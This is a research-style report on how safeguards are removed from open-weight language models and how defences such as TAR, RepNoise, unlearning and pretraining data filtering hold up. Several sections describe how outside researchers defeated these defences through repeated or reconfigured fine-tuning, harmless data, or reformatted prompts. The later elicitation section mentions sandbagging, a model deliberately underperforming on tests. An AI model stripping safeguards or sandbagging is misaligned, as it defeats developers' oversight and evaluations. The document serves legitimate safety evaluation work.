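By 2026, removing a model's refusals no longer required a research group. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a May 2026 Financial Times article in the Irish Times, describes how the FT used free software to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. The software's developer said he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google called the technique "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

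Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models, hosts thousands of models that people have altered. An NPR report from May 2026, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News), and a November article by Stokel-Walker (2026), *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, both give counts. Tech Against Terrorism published another count in October.

| Date of count | What was counted | Number | Source |
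|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Models on Hugging Face with refusals removed by direct editing | about 600 | WXXI News |
| May 2026 | The same | over 6,000 | WXXI News |
| May 2026 | Models made with one program, according to its developer | over 3,500 | The Irish Times |
| July 2026 | Models on Hugging Face tagged as uncensored or altered to remove safeguards | over 6,500 | Stokel-Walker |
| Autumn 2026 | Repositories on Hugging Face advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards | over 29,000 | CBS News |

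Only the two NPR figures count the same thing at different times, and they show a tenfold rise in about two years. Tech Against Terrorism used a broader definition, so the jump from 6,500 to 29,000 doesn't mean the number quadrupled over the summer. The developer of the removal software claims 13 million downloads of models made with it. That figure is his own, and one person can download many models.

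These numbers don't measure harm. People also use unrestricted models for cybersecurity research, and police can use them to simulate attacks. The evidence of misuse in the NPR report is anecdotal. For example, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives, and a user of a cybercrime forum recommended removal software to someone planning scam calls. Apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models it studied.

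The evidence of harm from open-weight models in general is stronger. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Ding and Anderson don't say that the hackers had altered the model, so the case shows that criminals find such models useful, but not how much harm came from removing safeguards.

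The lack of documented cases is only modestly reassuring, because nobody can monitor how people use altered models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) judges that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, and that misuse is harder to prevent and trace. It recommends that developers assess a model's potential for harm before they release it.

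## Do safeguards built to resist tampering change the answer?

Since 2023, researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining, which ordinary refusal training was not designed to do. Tamper-resistant post-training aims to make restoring a dangerous ability take nearly as much work as teaching it to a model that never learned it in pretraining. No safeguard in the weights can do much better, because whoever holds the weights can always teach the model something new.

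Some tamper-resistant safeguards try to make refusals hard to remove, and others try to make the model forget dangerous knowledge. Only forgetting could help support the claim that a model is incapable of serious harm, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, however hard the refusal is to remove.

### What the defences train a model to do

There are four main families, and they overlap.

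- **Training against simulated tampering.** The best-known example is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates a malicious fine-tuning run, measures how harmful the model would be afterwards, and adjusts the starting weights so that the next simulated run does less damage.
- **Disrupting harmful representations.** A model turns text into patterns of internal activity, called representations, before it answers. RepNoise (Representation Noising), also from 2024, trains the model so that harmful text produces patterns close to random noise, which should leave fine-tuning little to build on.
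- **Self-destruction.** SEAM, from 2025, trains the model so that the weight changes that would improve it at harmful tasks make it worse at harmless ones. Anyone who retrains it for harm should end up with a broken model.
- **Unlearning.** The developer collects dangerous material in a "forget set" and ordinary material in a "retain set", then trains the model to do badly on the forget set while still doing well on the retain set. The main version of TAR starts with unlearning and then tries to make it hard to reverse.

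Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, write out the objectives of TAR and SEAM. In simplified form, TAR looks for weights θ that minimise

E[H(A(θ))] + λR(θ)

Here A is a simulated attack drawn from a set the developer chose, H is how harmful the model is after that attack, and E is the average over attacks. R measures how much the model has lost on ordinary tasks, and λ sets how much that loss counts. The average covers only the attacks the developer thought to include, so the model isn't trained to resist any others. The developer also has to trade off H against R, and may end up with a model that resists tampering but isn't much use.

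### What happened when outsiders repeated the tests

The first published results looked strong. The RepNoise paper reported that its model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The TAR paper claimed that its model resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning (a step is one update of the weights), based on tests with 28 simulated adversaries.

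Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined both defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They tested the protected models the developers had released, using only the kinds of attack each group said it defended against.

Qi and colleagues first repeated the original tests of RepNoise, which had always presented the fine-tuning data in the same order. This time they shuffled the data and ran each test five times. At two of the settings, the worst of the five runs left the protected model about as harmful as the unprotected one.

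TAR's developers measured dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test. Their protected model scored about 25% on the biology questions, no better than guessing. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the fine-tuning attacks. The developers had reported that two of these failed completely and the third raised the score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, each raised the score above 60% at least once, close to the model's score before it had any protection.

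The published figures fell within the range of the new runs, so the developers had not misreported anything. But an attacker who fails can try again. If an attack works one time in five, someone who makes ten attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>).

The attacks also worked more reliably when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' fine-tuning code with a widely used standard program, and a slight change to the training schedule helped too. They found hidden knowledge in the first released version of TAR without any fine-tuning. They put the WMDP questions in the model's usual chat format and had people or another AI model read the whole answer, whereas the original test had only compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. The score rose from about 25% to over 45%.

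TAR's developers independently released a second version that did not have this flaw. It often gave garbled answers to harmless biology questions, however, such as "What is microbiology?", and it had lost a good deal of general skill:

| Test | Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Second version of TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Programming | 54.7% | 21.1% |
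| Harmful requests answered, first collection | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests answered, second collection | 4.3% | 18.8% |

The last two rows cover harmful requests in general. Training the model to forget about biological weapons seems to have weakened its ordinary refusals.

Qi and colleagues also object that TAR's developers gave an average over the 28 adversaries as their headline result. Only two of these adversaries used a common kind of fine-tuning that takes less computing power, and the developers themselves had found that it could get past the defence. Suppose, for example, that 26 attacks leave the score at 25% and two raise it to 60%. The average is 27.5%, which looks like a success, but an attacker would use one of the two that work.

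The most important test for an inability argument used fine-tuning data unrelated to the forgotten subject. Just 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning TAR on its own retain set, the material its developers wanted it to keep, largely restored its WMDP score. Since this data didn't teach the forgotten subject, the knowledge must have remained in the weights.

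Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR worked mainly by making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable. An attack that ran into this instability would fail, making the model look as if it had forgotten. They tested only two defences on fairly small models and don't claim that better defences are impossible. In the abstract of the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* cautions against over-reliance on such methods "in their current state".

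### Later tests of more defences

The same problem affects unlearning more widely. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites work by Deeb and Roger, who recovered more than 88% of the supposedly unlearned knowledge by fine-tuning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that one popular method had suppressed. The survey describes existing unlearning as about as fragile as ordinary safety training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) extends the criticism to methods designed to resist tampering, because the suppressed knowledge is still in the released weights.

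Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models with 8 billion parameters. None of the 21 protected models withstood full-strength attacks without losing much of its usefulness. They also tested protected models released by other groups. One of these, TAR, lowered the worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12, but it scored only about 18% on a general test before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the unprotected model.

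They then weakened the attack by limiting it to 64 steps and making only 2% of the training data harmful. A defence called Booster, tuned for this attack, cut one attacked model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. No version they tuned brought the score below 0.82 against full-strength fine-tuning. The weakened test alone would have made Booster look excellent.

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread by varying a single fine-tuning setting. TAR's WMDP score had barely moved after 510 steps at one value, but rose above 60% in about 66 steps at others. With RepNoise, a safeguard for which Rosati also led the original work, the model recovered in 30 to 40 steps at most values.

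These studies mostly concern fine-tuning, but Kuo and colleagues tested other modifications that require few resources. Protected models answered under 10% of harmful requests before the modifications and between 16% and 96% afterwards, depending on the model, the defence and the test. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise found that safeguards meant to resist harmful fine-tuning remained brittle under less resource-intensive tampering.

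### Why a cost claim is not an inability claim

Even if a defence one day passed every test researchers tried, that would show only that it resists the modifications tested, at the budgets tested. An argument that the model is incapable of serious harm has to cover the methods and budgets realistic attackers will have for as long as copies of the weights circulate, including methods nobody has invented yet.

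Tests can also only lower the estimated cost of restoring an ability. If somebody restores it for 50 dollars, the cost is at most 50 dollars, but a failed attempt at that price doesn't show that the cost is higher, because a better method might work for 10. Claims of durability therefore tend to shrink. Casper and colleagues note that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the best defences in independent tests have lasted only several hundred steps.

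A developer could make a more modest claim, such as that restoring the ability costs at least 100,000 dollars. To support it, the developer would need to:

- say which ability the claim covers, at what level, and how much general skill the altered model must keep
- have skilled people try to defeat this particular defence, and use the cheapest method that works
- express the result in money, time, expertise and data as well as training steps
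- allow for cheaper computing and better methods over the life of the weights.

The number of training steps alone is a poor measure of cost. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data might be a bigger obstacle, but nobody knows how big. The cost can also fall over time. If it started at $100,000 and halved every year, it would be about $3,100 after five years.

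Qi and colleagues compare a well-defined claim to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, which is useful to a shop whose alarm brings the police in ten. A similar rating would be much less useful for open weights, because an attacker can work on a private copy without being interrupted.

Even so, a sound estimate of how hard the safeguards are to remove would help in assessing risk. In the earlier example, 1,000 people were able to remove a model's safeguards, and the chance that at least one of them would do so was 63%. If making removal harder cut that number to 50, the chance would fall to about 5%. A regulator might reasonably care a great deal about that difference. But a model altered by one of the 50 would be just as dangerous as one altered by any of the 1,000, so the developer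 would still have no evidence that the model is incapable of serious harm.

A claim about safeguards is closer to a claim of inability when restoring an ability takes as many resources as obtaining it some other way, because the release then doesn't make the ability easier for an attacker to get. But this is an argument about marginal risk. It becomes an argument for inability only if realistic attackers also can't teach the model the ability from scratch.

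### The case for continuing

Tamper resistance can be useful even if it doesn't stop every attacker. Rosati and colleagues treat preventing accidental damage to safeguards as a separate goal from stopping motivated attackers. Hossain and colleagues found some benefit of this kind. After fine-tuning on harmless data, a model protected by a method called CRL averaged 0.26 for harmfulness, against 0.35 for the unprotected model. Tamper resistance may also deter attackers who have little money or patience by making attacks more expensive and time-consuming.

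The methods may also improve. Kuo and colleagues added training against the modifications they had studied and reduced the success rates by 10% to 20%. Casper and colleagues suggest training against a wider range of tampering, running the defences for longer, or starting them during pretraining.

Some of these approaches may have limits. Rosati and colleagues analysed defences that slow fine-tuning, including one of their own. They proved that an attacker who knows enough about a broad class of such defences can restore the original speed, using resources that grow only in proportion to the model's size. They conclude that researchers will need methods that do something other than slow training.

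Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, report what is probably the strongest positive result for a method applied after pretraining. They trained a small model on English and Korean, treating Korean as the ability to remove, and a comparison model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model still learned it much faster, a difference that no test of its outputs beforehand would have revealed.

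They then trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the English-only one. The new model learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. This imitation training, called distillation, passed on the behavior without the hidden ability. The group therefore proposes unlearning an ability in the original model, partly scrambling the weights of a copy, and training the copy to imitate the unlearned model. At its strongest setting, this method matched the resistance of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much computing power.

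That achieves the aim of tamper-resistant post-training, at least on a small scale. The language model had only 100 million parameters, and the match with perfect filtering was measured on language and arithmetic tasks. The group also reports that the method makes unlearning harder to reverse on WMDP. For a large model, 60% of the cost of retraining would be enormous, though the added cost might be smaller for developers who already distil their models to make them cheaper to run.

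Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, intervened earlier, during pretraining, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed medical documents from the data and regularly adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical fine-tuning each model needed to predict medical text as well as a model trained on the unfiltered data.

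Their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens. A model with the same filtering but no suppression needed 0.10 million, and adding unlearning after pretraining raised that only to 0.15 million. The twentyfold gain is impressive, and much larger than the threefold gain for their smallest model. But 2.09 million tokens is still very little, about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion used to pretrain the model and about 4% of what Nous Research says it used to retrain a much larger Qwen model.

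It is also easier to measure how well a model predicts medical text than how useful it is at medicine. The suppressed model still did worse than the filtered one on medical questions after Glarou and Jaggi had continued the fine-tuning well past 2.09 million tokens. Restoring a practical ability may therefore take more fine-tuning than their main figure indicates, but they did not test a model large enough to show how much a dangerous ability would take.

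## Can keeping dangerous knowledge out of training support an inability claim?

Glarou and Jaggi removed medical documents from their pretraining data before they suppressed anything. This step is called filtering. Refusal training and unlearning act on a model that has already learned a dangerous subject, so anyone who undoes them recovers that knowledge. Filtering is meant to produce a model that never learned the subject. If filtering works, an attacker who removes the model's refusals still has to teach it the subject.

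Filtering is therefore a natural way to support an inability argument, but the argument still depends on how hard it is to teach the model the removed material.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

Most later work builds on an experiment that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reported in *Deep Ignorance*. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They used all the data for one model, and for the others they first removed text related to biological threats.

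The filter had two stages. First, a program searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which another AI model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this check and went straight into the training data. A small classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, then scored the rest so that harmless biology could be kept. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips and added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

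The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document that failed the first check. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the documents in a final phase that used more specialised data. A weaker version used the classifier in the final phase and removed 5.0% of the documents in that phase.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology questions in WMDP. They found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, so they dropped the ones that other models could answer from the options alone and made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models scored below the unfiltered model, but not as low as models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles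 a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. The group saw no loss on tests of unrelated abilities, such as general knowledge and common-sense reasoning.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text the filter had removed, making two passes through the data for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models with post-training defences.

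Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology quickly undid circuit breaking, much as harmless data had undone RepNoise, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores. This is the best evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, rather than having it in a suppressed form.

The models' resistance to fine-tuning on biology text is less impressive when measured in dollars than in training steps. O'Brien and colleagues say that their fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, assume that this covers all four runs and estimate that one run would cost about 50 dollars. If each run took 17 hours, it would cost about 170 dollars at the same price. Maiwald and colleagues also say the 10,000 steps were needed to recover the lost performance,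 whereas O'Brien and colleagues say the models withstood them. On either reading, the test is weak evidence about what the models could withstand from an attacker like the one OpenAI assumed in its study of gpt-oss, who could spend over a million dollars on computing.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many. They think finding good training data would be the bigger obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make and genuinely dangerous material might be harder to assemble. They add that nobody understands well how the effort spent on such data relates to the results of training on it.

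The models were also weak. The group stopped training once the unfiltered model got half of the WMDP questions right, and never trained any of the models to follow instructions.

### Why did a smaller cut make no difference to gpt-oss?

OpenAI reported a less encouraging result for gpt-oss-120b. It had filtered the pretraining data with GPT-4o's filter for hazardous content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and had cut several biology datasets by about half. To see whether the cut mattered, it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model that did about as well on general tests and whose biology data it had not cut in this way. After OpenAI retrained o4-mini to stop refusing, the two models did about equally well on biology too.

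OpenAI concluded that filtering had brought no easy gains. It also suggested, more hopefully, that training gpt-oss on more biology may not help an attacker much. That is reassuring only if gpt-oss is already safely below the dangerous level of capability, and it gives no reason to think that filtering put it there.

The most obvious difference from Deep Ignorance is the strength of the filter. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove everything on their subject, even though this meant losing a good deal of harmless text. OpenAI only halved the biology data, and a model can often learn the same fact from many documents. This halving is the difference OpenAI reports between gpt-oss and o4-mini, so comparing the two models does not test the weapons filter.

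Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, leaving half of the training data unlabeled. Their filter could then remove only about half of the text on the subjects they wanted to exclude, including virology and cybersecurity. The resulting model predicted text on those subjects as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training. If biology data behave the same way, halving the biology data would have weakened gpt-oss only slightly.

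Even small amounts of text that survive filtering can teach a model something. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that GPT-2 learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents. Their own experiments, which also used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, compared removing whole documents with removing individual medical words and phrases. With whole documents removed, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. With the words and phrases removed instead, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

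The tests may also explain some of the difference. O'Brien and colleagues mostly tested whether a model knew particular facts. OpenAI's tests included finding mistakes in laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment had failed, tasks where general reasoning might make up for some missing facts. gpt-oss is also roughly 17 times larger than the Deep Ignorance models, at about 120 billion parameters, and had extensive further training to improve its reasoning.

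Nobody can tell from these two studies how much each factor contributed. O'Brien and colleagues trained near-identical models on different data, so they could attribute the results to the filter. OpenAI compared two models it had built for different purposes, and other differences could have hidden an effect. A developer could settle the question by training a large reasoning model twice, once with a strict filter and once without, but that would be very expensive.

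### Does filtering work better on larger models?

Three studies from 2026 found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as models grow. Rathi and Radford trained language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues trained ones with up to 5 billion. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with up to 3 billion parameters and removed viral proteins from the data. So size alone probably doesn't explain the gpt-oss result. But all these models are smaller than those in Deep Ignorance, and far smaller than the leading open-weight models.

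An inability argument also has to show that the model is below a capability threshold, and a widening gap between filtered and unfiltered models does not show this. The gap can widen while both models improve, if the unfiltered one improves faster. Maiwald and colleagues tested how well their models' predictions of the effects of mutations in viral proteins correlated with laboratory results. Between the smallest and the largest model, the correlation rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it, about 36% as much, even though the filtered models had not been trained on any viral proteins. A large enough filtered model might therefore cross the threshold while still performing far worse than an unfiltered model of the same size.

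The studies differ widely on how much fine-tuning it takes to make up for a filter:

| Study | Largest model | What the filter removed | Measure of ability | Result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Text related to biological threats | Answering questions | Resisted up to 305 million tokens |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language | Predicting text | Little recovery after about 0.5 million tokens |
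| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Predicting protein sequences | Full recovery within 1.4 billion tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medical documents | Predicting text | Full recovery after 0.10 million tokens |

The groups probably got different results partly because they measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning their style and vocabulary, which takes much less text than learning their facts. That can't be the whole explanation, because Roland and colleagues also measured text prediction and saw little recovery. The subject, the strictness of the filter and the size of the model presumably matter too.

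The advantage of filtering over post-training methods varies just as much. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing the removal of whole documents took only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning as undoing a standard unlearning method, while undoing the removal of words and phrases took 13 times as much. Deep Ignorance found a more than tenfold advantage for removing whole documents, but the lower result in Rathi and Radford's models suggests that this advantage may not carry over to other subjects and filters.

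Maiwald and colleagues found that the cost of recovery rose with model size, from well under a dollar for their smallest models to $47–79 for the largest. They think this cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models. For document filtering, Glarou and Jaggi found that the amount of text needed did not rise with model size. Their smallest model needed 0.13 million tokens and their largest needed 0.10 million. The protein study also leaves out the cost of finding the data, because most protein sequences are public.

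### What can a filtered model still do?

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information it is given later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to the filter mostly prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the inner workings of models, also treats online search as a limit on what any change to training can guarantee.

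O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model may not add much, because someone who can find the right passage with a search tool could read it themselves. That seems right for a single fact in one abstract, but it is less convincing when a novice needs help to find, understand and combine material from many papers. OpenAI gave gpt-oss a web browser in its biology tests because the company's earlier work had shown that browsing substantially improves the results. Testing a filtered model without search could therefore miss much of what the model can help people do.

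A capable model might also work out some of what the filter removed. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a statement by Thinking Machines, which publishes open-weight models, calls this possibility an open research question. A model can't work out the result of an experiment that nobody has described to it by reasoning alone. But if it knows plenty of ordinary biology, it may be able to narrow down the options, and a user with a laboratory could try them.

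Permitted data can also improve a filtered model's performance on viral tasks. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only. This closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model on one set of viral tests and 33% on another, although it still trailed an unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning. The filtered model was learning a general skill and applying it to viruses, rather than uncovering knowledge the filter had hidden.

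### Why biology suits filtering better than hacking does

Thinking Machines argues that much dangerous biology consists of specific findings, such as which conditions and reagents make a procedure work. A model learns these from particular documents, so a developer can try to leave those documents out of training. O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, from general tendencies. Filtering out toxic text has not reliably stopped models from producing it on request, perhaps because writing toxic text doesn't require precise knowledge.

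Filtering training data is poorly suited to removing cyber skills. To break into a system, a model has to read code, find where it behaves in ways its programmer didn't intend, and write a program that exploits the mistake. Programmers use the first two skills whenever they fix a bug. A developer could filter out hacking tutorials, but removing the underlying skill would mean filtering out a great deal of ordinary programming data too, and few people would want the resulting model. Developers also teach programming in post-training, which a pretraining filter doesn't affect.

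Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. No training document could have described these vulnerabilities, so the model must have found them by applying general skill. Filtering could still remove details of known attacks, but much of that information is easy to look up.

Roland and colleagues filtered out cybersecurity, with results similar to those for other subjects. However, their data were research papers, and they measured how well the model predicted the text of such papers. A model could do badly at that and still be good at finding flaws in code. They also filtered out Lisp, an uncommon programming language that is much easier to filter out than programming in general. They warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two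 overlap heavily.

Some biological work also depends on troubleshooting and practical judgement, which may be as hard to filter out as programming. The gpt-oss comparison included tests of these skills. A filter is most likely to help where the harm requires specific facts that are rare in ordinary text and hard to find.

### Which developers filter their data?

Rathi and Radford report that most leading developers do some basic filtering for safety, citing OpenAI, Google and Meta. O'Brien and colleagues, who also cite Anthropic, found in 2025 that none of the developers' statements gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result. An outside reviewer can't tell from such a statement whether a filter was closer to the one in Deep Ignorance or to the halving in gpt-oss.

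Some developers of specialised biological models have excluded specific kinds of data from training. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. Other researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities, which have both helpful and harmful uses.

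Roland and colleagues propose an alternative for developers who want to keep the knowledge for trusted customers. During pretraining, their method directs what the model learns about each sensitive subject into a separate part of the network, which the developer can delete before publishing the weights. The reduced models resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtered ones. When half of the labels were missing, the reduced models matched an unfiltered model that had completed 60% of its training, while filtered models matched one that had completed 85%. Roland and colleagues don't yet know whether the separation would survive post-training.

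### What could the developer of a filtered model claim?

A developer with good results could claim that its model fails the proxy tasks for a particular biological harm, even with its refusals removed and search available, and that it still fails them after fine-tuning up to a stated budget. This would be an inability argument because it doesn't depend on anything an attacker could switch off. As with tamper-resistant safeguards, the budget would have to cover what realistic attackers could spend. The developer still could not claim that nobody will ever teach the model the missing subject.

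A description of the filter is not enough to support the claim, since gpt-oss shows that a developer can cut a lot of data and see no effect. The developer would still need to:

- test the finished model after all post-training, because later data may put back what the filter removed
- fine-tune it on unrelated text, which should bring nothing back, and on related subjects that the filter allowed
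- fine-tune it on the missing subject with the best data a capable attacker could collect, and continue until the ability returns or the budget runs out
- give it documents and search tools, both before and after fine-tuning
- include practical tasks such as troubleshooting as well as questions about facts.

The developer should also report results for each hazard separately. In the largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues tested family by family, retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the total decline in predicting viral sequences. They also accounted for most of the decline in predicting mutations, and some other families showed almost no change. An average over all viruses would have made the filter look effective against families it hardly affected.

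## How can a developer test what a downloadable model could be made to do?

A developer needs to run most of these tests on any open-weight model, whether or not the training data was filtered, because people may be able to get far more out of the model than a tester can by simply prompting the released version.

### Why a test of the released version gives only a lower bound

A failed test shows only that the model failed with those prompts and tools, so the testers' best score is a lower bound on what it can do. Trying more prompts can raise that bound, but nobody can try them all. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that there are far more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe.

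Downloaders can also change the model itself, so Tse and colleagues advise developers to think of a release as a range of possible models, including versions that have been compressed or merged with other models.

Che and colleagues measured how much a prompt-only test can miss. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and made several versions with each method, for a total of 65 models. They tried to recover the knowledge with five prompting methods and six kinds of tampering, which change the model's weights or internal activity. The scores below are for the biology questions in WMDP, where guessing gets about 25%. For each method, the scores come from the version that best combined unlearning with general skill.

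| Model | Score before any attack | Best score from prompting | Best score from tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting (a form of circuit breaking) | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A developer who tested the rerouted model only with prompts would have concluded that it contained almost no knowledge of biology. Tampering raised its score to within four points of the original model's. The fine-tuning runs in the study used at most 128 examples and 16 steps, which is probably too little to teach a model much biology from scratch. The TAR model resisted tampering best, but its output often wasn't fluent.

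Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompting method on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as a private AISI prompting method on 60. But prompting worked better than tampering on the original Llama model, which had no unlearning to undo, so testers should use both. All the models in the study came from one small Llama model, and larger models may behave differently.

Removing refusals is a first step, but it isn't enough to show what a model could be made to do. A helpful-only model attempts every task, but it may do so clumsily, with no web browser and only one attempt. An attacker can train it for a particular task, give it better tools and let it try many times. Any of these could raise the model's score even if it already refuses nothing.

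### From a way of causing harm to a test result

Goemans and colleagues' template for a cyber inability argument sets out what a developer has to show. It starts with risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, a person without technical expertise uses the AI model to attack critical national infrastructure. They say the developer should examine at least the easiest ways of causing serious harm, since an AI model too weak for those is unlikely to manage harder ones.

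The developer then chooses proxy tasks for each risk model. In the example, these are two sets of "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. The challenges are easy to grade because the model either finds the string or doesn't. One set tests whether the model can discover weaknesses, and the other tests whether it can exploit them. Each set has a pass mark based on how well people at different skill levels do.

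Testers can then let the model work as an agent by itself, have a person supervise it and give hints, or run an experiment in which people attempt the tasks with the model's help. These methods can give different results. A skilled attacker might build an agent that does better than the attacker would by chatting with the model, so Goemans and colleagues want the agent tested separately.

To establish inability from a score below the pass mark, the developer must also argue that the testers did not under-elicit the model, meaning that they did not miss some of its ability. Testers may miss ability because they didn't try hard enough, or because the model deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought existing models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, and considered it less relevant to an argument only about misuse.

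They also list "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it:

| Evidence against under-elicitation | Defeater |
|---|---|
| The testers follow public leaderboards and research to keep up with the best methods | Some people have reasons to keep their improvements secret |
| The model still fails after the testers fine-tune it on successful demonstrations | A state may have better training data, such as a private database of software vulnerabilities |
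| Fine-tuning should expose a model that is sandbagging | The demonstrations may not suit the model, or its abilities may have jumped so suddenly that it can resist the fine-tuning |

For the first two defeaters, Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the capability threshold conservatively, so that somewhat better methods or data wouldn't make the model dangerous. They also want independent reviewers to read the testers' report and the transcripts of individual runs.

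Under one proposed approach, testers can make less effort when the risk model assumes an unsophisticated attacker. For sophisticated attackers, testers should combine prompting, tools, agent software and fine-tuning, and keep refining them until further gains are small. The lower standard is hard to justify for open-weight models, because novices can download versions that experts have improved.

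### Does fine-tuning reliably reveal hidden skills?

Much of the evidence against under-elicitation comes from fine-tuning, so it matters how often fine-tuning fails to bring out an ability the model has. This is hard to measure in ordinary models because nobody knows what hidden abilities they have. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by deliberately hiding skills they knew the models had.

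In one study, researchers trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without using the password. Since they knew how well each model did with the password, they could measure how much of its ability they had failed to recover.

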